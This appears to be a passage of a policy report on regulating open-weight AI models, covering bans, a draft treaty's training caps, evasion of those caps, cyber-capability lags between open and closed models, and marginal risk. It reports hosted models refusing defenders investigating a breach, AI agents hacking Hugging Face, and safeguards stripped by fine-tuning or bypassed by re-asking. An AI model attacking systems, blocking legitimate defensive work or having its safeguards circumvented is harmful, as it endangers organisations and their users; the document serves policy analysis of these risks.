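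Diplomacy and law also limit what Washington can do. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding the firms to the Entity List in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Sharma writes that a ban on downloads may be unlawful, and that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's purchases. For example, the defence budget bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is also unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way.

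### Do bans bind only the law-abiding?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks that bans on guns and child sexual abuse material do some good even though some people break them. The usual objection to banning a published model is that only honest people would obey. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop American companies and researchers while wrongdoers abroad downloaded the weights, and compares this argument to the claim that gun laws disarm everyone except criminals.

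MacCarthy replies that wrongdoers also depend on companies the law can reach. They would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face, or run the model on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A ban would push dangerous models into criminal parts of the internet that ordinary businesses would want to avoid.

Banning model pages on Hugging Face would not stop a determined person from getting the files, since people shared LLaMA by torrent and kept private backups of VibeVoice. Controls on rented hardware would work better for models as large as Kimi K3, which most people can't run any other way. Neither measure would work well for a model that fits on a gaming computer.

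The ban would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because the closed models would not help it investigate an attack. If American companies had to give up Chinese open models, they would lose a tool that attackers with their own hardware could keep using. This is one reason Uren opposes an outright ban. He also notes that the models are cheaper and that companies can run them privately on their own machines. MacCarthy proposes a narrower ban on models that have failed a safety assessment. That would avoid much of the harm to defenders, provided the assessment could identify the models that help attackers more than defenders.

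MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts are a serious gap. If American companies stop offering a model, customers can go to a company in a country with no such rule. MacCarthy proposes that the United States cooperate with China on narrow technical dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the two governments share an interest. By September, Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese companies' most advanced models, so it also seemed to see a danger in unlimited release. But the two governments would have to agree on which models to restrict, and each might suspect the other of trying to hold back its industry.

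### Leaving existing models alone

Governments could instead accept that existing models will stay in circulation and restrict later ones. American negotiators made a similar change after 1955, when they turned from abolishing nuclear weapons to halting the production of fissile material. MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep using weights that are already public, because Scher and colleagues say nobody can feasibly stop them, but it restricts how much training anyone may do in the future.

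The draft measures training in floating-point operations, which are individual calculations. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each. The draft would ban training any more models on that scale and would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations.

| Operations in one training run | New model | Model from before the agreement |
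|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Under the proposed limits, people who had downloaded it could keep using it, but DeepSeek could not train a similar model from scratch. For runs that need approval, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the operations in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run before it began.

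This arrangement avoids the accounting problem because nobody has to know how many copies of V3 exist. It might also be easier to negotiate than a halt in plutonium production. The Soviet Union objected that a halt would preserve the larger American stockpile. But any country can download a published model, so existing open weights give no one a lasting advantage. Closed models would still cause a dispute, since their owners would keep them.

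The agreement would be safe only if the models already in circulation were safe enough to leave there. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which takes more intrusive inspection. In August 2025, they thought existing models were probably too weak for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. Nearly a year later, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of similar attacks before long. Each dangerous model published before an agreement would be one more left in circulation under it.

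The American rule of November 2026 shows how a government can restrict later models without a treaty. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Z.AI had planned a November release of GLM-5.5, which has roughly three trillion weights. Better defences against distillation had already delayed the model, and the new limits on computing could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

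These accounts of expected delays are anonymous, and neither company expects to stop. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that DeepSeek built competitive open models with limited computing power, partly because developers can improve models with better algorithms as well as more chips. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. They could still be useful if the aim is to gain six months to test models or repair software.

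### Further training of a published model

A limit on new models would achieve little if developers could keep improving old ones. On 23 November, four days after the American rule took effect, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion weights. If so, a developer short of chips can get much of the benefit of a larger model by reworking a smaller one.

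This is why the MIRI draft counts fine-tuning and other further training. A common rule of thumb for estimating the amount is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

For Kimi K3, the cap of 10²³ operations would allow further training on about 160 billion tokens. Inspectors who didn't trust a developer's figures could estimate the number of operations themselves, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, and compare the result with the developer's total.

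DeepSeek's R1 shows that such a cap could matter. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further to reason at length before answering. Scher and colleagues estimate about 3 × 10²⁴ training operations for V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. These figures are rough, but the difference is probably several times the cap, so the draft would have blocked the further training.

The cap would not stop anyone from removing a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 10,000 harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 16,000 times less than the cap and 1,600 times less than the amount that needs approval. A limit low enough to catch this would also cover a hospital adapting a model to its own records or a student fine-tuning one for homework.

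Developers could also try to split training into several runs, because the draft applies its cap to each run separately. A developer might stop just below 10²³ operations, call the result finished and start another run from there. To detect this, inspectors would have to add up all the training a model had received since the agreement began. For a published model, that would mean tracing how strangers had altered, merged and renamed it. A developer would also have a reason to describe an upgraded old model as a new one, because the limit for new models is ten times higher. Inspectors could check the starting weights, but only at declared sites.

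Small undeclared clusters are a greater problem for the limit on further training than for the limit on new models. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, an owner with no duty to declare the chips could break the 10²³ limit on further training in about 73 days.

Memory requirements give some protection for the largest models. Sixteen H100s cannot hold Kimi K3's files. A common way of retraining every weight takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 45 terabytes for Kimi K3, which would require more than 300 H200s. Governments might detect a cluster of that size. But other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra ones, and smaller models need far less memory with any method.

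Several small clusters could also train a model together over the internet. The draft would prohibit research on this kind of training, while Harack and colleagues assume the training will become practical with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

It isn't always clear which operations count as training, either. Developers often have a model write thousands of answers and then train it, or another model, on the best ones. Writing the answers looks like ordinary use, so a developer could argue that only the later step counts toward the total. A limit on training also wouldn't cover what users can gain without changing the weights, by giving the model better prompts, better tools or more time to reason.

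Better training methods would weaken the cap over time, as they would a ceiling on chips. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, an upgrade that took 10²⁴ operations in early 2025 would take about 10²³ by early 2027, roughly the amount the draft allows. To keep the same protection, governments would also have to lower the 16-chip threshold to about five chips after one year and about two after two years, and would then be regulating individual computers.

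Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, as well as training itself. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Such a restriction would also be hard to enforce, because a more efficient method can spread as a file, just as weights can.

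## Whether an old model loses its power

An agreement that leaves existing models in circulation, as MIRI's draft treaty would, is easier to accept if those models become less dangerous with age. Hacking is the best test of whether they do, because defenders can repair software and several organisations have measured how well open and closed models attack it.

### How defenders get ahead

On one view, a public model gradually matters less. The strongest closed models appear months before open ones of similar ability, so defenders can use them first to find flaws in their software, fix them and send the fixes to users. By the time an attacker can download a comparable model, defenders have fixed the flaws that are easiest to find. The attacker's model also lacks information about software written after its training ended, and defenders have meanwhile moved on to better models.

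Anthropic reports that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in February 2026, more than people had reported from all sources in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity and shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148. In June, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2, which is about as good as Opus 4.6 at small hacking tasks. By then, those flaws were already fixed in up-to-date copies of Firefox, so nobody could use GLM-5.2 to find them there.

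Repairs sped up after that. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, once it had access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account, describes how nine government organisations used frontier models for a month to search their own systems for weaknesses. They spent £13,000 on tokens and fixed every critical weakness they found.

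These figures count the flaws that defenders fixed, and nobody knows how many are left. If a model like Mythos Preview could find 500 flaws in Firefox, 423 fixes would remove most of them, but if it could find 5,000, they would remove less than a tenth. Programmers also keep writing new code, often with the same kinds of mistakes, which an old model can recognise.

### Falling behind without getting worse

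A model can weaken compared with its rivals and the defences it faces, which is relative decay. Absolute decay would mean that it could do less than before on the same task under the same conditions, and this doesn't happen to a file of weights. The LLaMA weights that leaked in 2023 still do the same arithmetic on the same prompt. If a drive fails, the owner can restore the file from another copy. If old software stops working on new chips, the owner can keep an old machine or adapt the program.

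A model can fall behind newer ones within months. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built that simulation and has since built harder ones. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions might have refused the task.

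Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July, is now much further behind the best closed models than it was then, but it is no worse at attacking a small, weakly defended network. The better models protect the owner of such a network only if the owner uses them for defense or installs security fixes that others make with them.

A model's outdated knowledge gives even less protection, because a user can paste in the code of a program released yesterday or connect the model to a search engine. This takes some effort, but much less than training a new model.

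Repairs can even help attackers until users receive them. Open-source developers often publish a fix before it reaches users, and anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which GLM-5.3 turned published but unshipped Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, that required only one click from the victim. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes a similar test in which the hosted Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. Faster repair reduces the danger only if users also receive the repairs faster.

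### Getting more from the same weights

The owner of an old model can also make it more capable than it was at release, most simply by letting it work for longer. Lyptus Research measured the hacking tasks that models could complete by how long a human would need to do them. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex, with its weights unchanged, managed 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million.

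Lyptus also found that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the gain from the larger budget equals about ten months of progress at the frontier:

5.7 months × log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 10 months

GPT-5.3 Codex is a hosted model, but someone running an open model can also raise its token budget, and this gets cheaper each year as running costs fall. The extra tokens let an old model do more against a target that hasn't changed, though they may not improve its rank among models, because newer ones may gain as much or more from them.

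Better tools can also make an old model more useful. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says AI bug reports suddenly became useful because the models had become much more capable and Mozilla's engineers had become much better at steering them, running many at once and filtering out false alarms. Mozilla doesn't say how much of the improvement came from each. The engineers' techniques would presumably work with other models, including older ones.

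RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes another shortcut, in which one AI model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made in breaking into a system. A weak model might therefore get further on a network where somebody has already left a way in.

Fine-tuning can add skills as well as remove safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The gains extended to ordinary programming. GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. It is unconfirmed whether both versions started from the same base weights. If they did, the improvement is good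 evidence of what further training can do for an old model. GLM-5.4 is a clearer case, because Z.AI built it on an existing model.

An old model such as GLM-5.2 makes none of these gains unless someone upgrades it, and an attacker who can afford the hardware to run a newer open model will usually choose the newer model instead. Upgrades matter most if developers stop releasing new open models, as might happen under MIRI's draft treaty.

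### How far behind the open models are

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open one. This lag gives defenders a head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the lag for hacking at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

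AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to find which earlier closed models they matched. It used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking encryption, attacking a website or working out how a program operates without its source code. Eighteen tasks were suitable for a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

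GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, which test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack by itself. In one of these, The Last Ones, the attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

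The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. The extra runs wouldn't help with a step V4-Pro can't manage at all, but the lower price matters for easier work. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

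Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering, and AISI got around this by asking again.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer networks. The results don't show whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence about well-protected targets. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It tested only hacking, so the estimate doesn't apply to other abilities. The estimate also doesn't show how quickly open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April.

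On 23 July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint test of Kimi K3, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 performed better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. On average, they gained the ability to run any code on the target in 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

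On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. They call the results preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

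The joint test found a wider gap in scores, but this doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag. The earlier study matched each open model with an older closed one, while the joint test compared K3 with the best models of July. After a sudden advance at the frontier, an open model can be far behind in score but only a few months behind in time. K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. One success in ten is a low rate, though, and open models may take much longer to become reliable.

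*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security firm Irregular, found a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on the firm's set of long attack scenarios. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and K3 did so by the summer. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with knowledge of hacking than with the reliability and efficiency that a long operation requires.

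Results for GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced on 14 August, depend heavily on the test. Z.AI reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both on ExploitBench. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines several tests into one index and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

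| Who measured the lag | What they measured | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | Open models generally | 5.7 |
| Barry | Combined hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 |

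These estimates agree fairly well, considering how different the tests are. The newest figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range, so the lag may have stopped shrinking. But one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

### How long defenders are exposed

Whether a lag of 4 to 7 months is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose that defences take *A* months to catch up with a new capability, counting from the day it first appears in any model, and that open weights with the same capability follow after *L* months. Then:

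exposed period = *A* − *L*, or zero if *L* is larger than *A*

The 22 Firefox flaws are an example of the best case. Mozilla shipped its fixes before any comparable open model existed, so the defence time *A* was shorter than the open-model lag *L*, and users who updated had no exposed period. If defences take a year, the exposed period is 5 to 8 months.

| Time defences need (*A*) | Exposed period if *L* = 4 | Exposed period if *L* = 7 |
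|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| No defence ever comes | Never ends | Never ends |

A defence that takes a year would have left an exposed period of only 2 to 6 months with the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months. The shorter lag has added about 2 to 3 months to that period, assuming defenders are no faster than before.

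Nobody has measured *A*, and no single value would fit every target. A browser that updates itself may be safe within weeks of a fix. A hospital may keep a scanner for fifteen years, even though the manufacturer no longer fixes its software. The twelve-month figure is only an illustration, though the programmer jyn has a similar period in mind in *a year to fix security*. Jyn warns that almost anyone with some savings can run a small version of GLM-5.3 continuously, so attacks can now run in a loop with hardly any human involvement.

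New capabilities also keep arriving. If a new one appears every six months, with *A* = 12 and *L* = 4, the first leaves defenders exposed from month 4 to month 12, the second from month 10 to month 18, and the third from month 16 to month 24. Each old model loses its power on schedule, but from month 4 onward defenders are always exposed to at least one capability.

A developer can shorten the exposed period by waiting before publishing a model's weights. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it planned to hold back the weights for two weeks, which would add half a month to *L*. This would shorten an exposed period of 5 to 8 months only slightly, but the delay is a small burden on the developer.

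The formula also assumes that attackers have to wait for open weights. Some can bypass a hosted model's safeguards or buy access from an illegal reseller, so their attacks may begin well before month *L*, and delaying the open release would not prevent them.

### Attacks and defences in 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents that attacked the company in July uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run their code. They then took control of the machine, stole passwords and access keys, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They performed tens of thousands of actions, some of them decoys.

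After hosted models blocked their requests, investigators used GLM-5.2 to sort the real damage from the decoys. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company during the analysis. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check a model they can run in-house before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

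OpenAI's own models carried out the attack, and the defence included an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. It had been public for only a month and was several months behind the frontier, but it was good enough for the work and didn't refuse.

This means *A* and *L* are not independent. Suppose developers hold back open weights for three more months, so that *L* rises from 4 to 7. If *A* stays at 12, the exposed period falls from 8 months to 5. But if some defenders depend on open models and now need 15 months, their exposed period is still 8 months. Developers of hosted models could avoid much of this problem by giving verified investigators access without the usual blocks.

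A security consultant told Axios that within two weeks of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Some had gotten the model to explain how to get around its own restrictions.

Evidence of actual harm came later. On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. Experts saw software companies finding far more vulnerabilities but had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

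*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers connect software written for professional security testing to an AI model, which then searches continuously for weaknesses. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks to the wide availability of this software and to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

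The timing fits the exposed-period model. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April, and the weights of Kimi K3, which could sometimes do the same, came out in July. If defences need a year from April, the exposed period runs from late July 2026 to April 2027, and attacks began to rise in its second or third month. But this is a weak test, because the NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access to hosted ones, and the attack software was spreading at the same time. Attacks might have risen in September even if nobody had published K3.

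According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. For an organisation that leaves an old access key unsecured, the defence already exists, and *A* is the time the organisation takes to apply it. Some organisations have failed to do so for years. Last year's open model won't become harmless to them just because other people have better models.

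These organisations can end their exposure without any weights being recalled. Current attack programs are noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. An attacker's model can fail a thousand times as long as one attempt works, but a defender who lets a model change a hospital's network has to worry about every mistake. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* likewise argues that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. If so, *A* may stay long even though the best models reach defenders first.

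### Targets that nobody can patch quickly

In some fields, the defence may take many years or never arrive. The most worrying example is protecting people from a engineered virus. If a model could help someone make one, a better model in a government laboratory might help design a vaccine, but vaccinating billions of people is much slower than sending out a software update. The first Covid-19 vaccines to pass large trials took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. The whole process would have to be repeated for a different virus.

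Old models could therefore remain dangerous for much longer in biology than in hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models already outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting experiments. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. Neither result shows that GLM-5.2 could guide a novice through making a weapon. But if an open model ever can, its danger will depend on the vaccines, masks and clean air that people actually have, not on how it compares with newer models.

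A period of exposure to biological threats need not be permanent. Better ventilation would reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences. These defences work against a class of threats, so governments could build them before knowing which virus to expect. However, they take years to put in place, and AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months covers only hacking, so it can't be used to estimate how long biologists would have.

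### Tritium, plutonium and forgotten skills

Some nuclear weapons do lose power with age. Many contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the explosion. Tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years, so the fraction left after *t* years is:

fraction left = 2^(−*t* ÷ 12.3)

About 57 percent of a weapon's tritium remains after ten years and about a quarter after twenty-five. A state that cannot replace the tritium will eventually have weapons that don't work as designed. This is absolute decay, and it means the owner needs a continuing supply, which inspectors can watch.

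The main isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stockpile loses less than 0.2 percent of it in half a century. Model weights also last, so governments can't count on either disappearing with time.

People's skills may be less durable. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb designers rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down. They based this on interviews with designers and on the history of how the weapons spread. If design work stopped and the last experienced designers retired without training successors, some of this knowledge would die with them. A state that later wanted the bomb would have to reinvent part of it, even with the old documents, so in that limited sense the world could uninvent nuclear weapons.

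Something like this has happened on a small scale. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had lost the knowledge to make a material for one American warhead, because they had kept few records in the 1980s and almost everyone who knew the process had left. The United States learned to make it again, but only after delays and extra expense.

Weights preserve much of the skill that people would lose. A model learns to write attack code from examples and practice, much as a person does. Its developer couldn't write out what it has learned as instructions, but anyone can copy the weights. An apprentice needs years to replace a skilled hacker who retires, whereas a copy of GLM-5.2 will be as good at hacking in 2046 as it is now, and its user won't need to have met anyone who knew how it worked. RAND's finding that AI agents put hacking within reach of novices suggests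 that models have already begun to substitute for human skill.

Models only partly substitute for human skill. K3 usually failed to finish the attack on The Last Ones, and a human expert could presumably have helped it past the steps where it got stuck. Mozilla's engineers had to learn how to get good results from a model they already had. In a biology laboratory, somebody still has to handle the cells, and a model can only describe what to do. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument still applies to tasks that depend on such skills, though a lack of practice matters less when a model can troubleshoot the experiment.

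A person who downloads K3 also gets little of what Moonshot's engineers know about making it, such as how they chose the training data and what to do when a large training run goes wrong. If every developer stopped training large models for a generation, much of that knowledge might disappear, as bomb designers' knowledge could. It might then be hard to build another K3, but anyone who had kept a copy could still run it.

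## Whether the capability would have spread without the release

The release of Kimi K3 changed little if another company would soon have published an equally capable model, even though a copy of K3 may work for decades. In that case, the release only made the capability spread some months earlier. Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, expects open models to cross every important threshold eventually, regardless of the law, and thinks heavy restrictions would only have "slightly delayed the inevitable".

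### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

The marginal risk of a release is what it adds to the danger that would exist anyway:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if it does not

Without the release, attackers could still use older open models, trick a hosted model into helping, or rely on ordinary hacking tools. Suppose these give an attacker a 10 percent chance of breaking into a network, and the new model raises it to 12 percent. The marginal risk from the release is 2 percentage points, even if the attacker uses the new model every time.

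NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) used this idea to advise President Biden on whether to restrict open weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if all of these were true:

- Published weights create more of the risk than hosted models do.
- Large AI models create more of it than smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
- Future releases would add to the risk from weights that are already public.

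NTIA found too little evidence about the risks of publishing model weights either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the models, compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access if the risks grew. An immediate ban would have prevented some of the research needed to assess those risks, and the risks would have persisted if other countries kept publishing weights.

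The plan depended on what NTIA called a "policymaking runway", the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones. Officials could test the best closed models to learn what open ones would soon be able to do, and act before the capability became public.

Much of the evidence behind this advice is now out of date. In July 2024, NTIA wrote that no model gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet. AISI has since found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. NTIA also thought that hackers might not bother to adopt open models, but British officials now list them among the causes of a marked rise in attacks. NTIA put the lead time at months or years, but for hacking it has shrunk to 4 to 7 months.

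These findings strengthen the case for restrictions, but they don't invalidate NTIA's method. A more basic problem, which NTIA recognised, is that evidence of danger may appear only after a release. The British and American governments published their preliminary test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights, so even an alarming result would have left them almost no time to respond.

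### How a capability spreads without its weights

One way a capability can spread without a release is through cheaper training. Estimates that Barnett cites suggest that better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Moonshot reports that K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, its model from July 2025. The table applies these rates to a training run that initially costs $100 million, assuming that the cost falls in proportion to the computing power required.

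| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Moonshot, K2 to K3) | $40 million | $16 million | $6.4 million |
| 3-fold (lowest estimate Barnett cites) | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| 60-fold (highest estimate Barnett cites) | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $460 |

The cost would take five years to fall to $1 million at the lowest of these rates, and just over a year at the highest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how hard the trend is to measure. It compares models trained with similar computing power at different dates, and finds gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale of ability.

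Small developers may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. One was the switch from an older design, which read text one word at a time, to the transformer, which processes many words at once. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A company with a large data centre gains much more from these changes than a group with a few dozen chips.

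Capabilities can also spread through published research, since developers can learn a technique from a paper without seeing another company's weights. Lambert traces one of K3's main components to Gated Delta Networks, a technique that researchers introduced in late 2024, building on earlier academic work. By mid-2026, K3, Alibaba's Qwen models and Nvidia's Nemotron models all used related designs.

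Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, copies ability more directly. In its classic form, the new model (the student) learns to match the probability that the existing one (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. Training reduces this quantity, added up over all the possible tokens:

loss = −Σ *p*(token) × log *q*(token)

Distillation can train a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can calculate these probabilities. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the tokens the model outputs, so the student learns less from each answer. The host can also limit the number of questions, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Publishing the weights removes these obstacles, so a release spreads the model itself and also makes it easier to distill.

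### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using a purpose-built internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. The main target was supposedly Claude Fable 5, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. If the accusation was right and distillation explained the performance of Moonshot's K3, much of Fable's ability had spread within weeks, even though Anthropic never published the model's weights.

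According to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), several researchers objected that the government had offered no evidence for its claims and that a model's answers are not copyrighted anyway. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, the time between Fable's release on 1 July and K3's launch.

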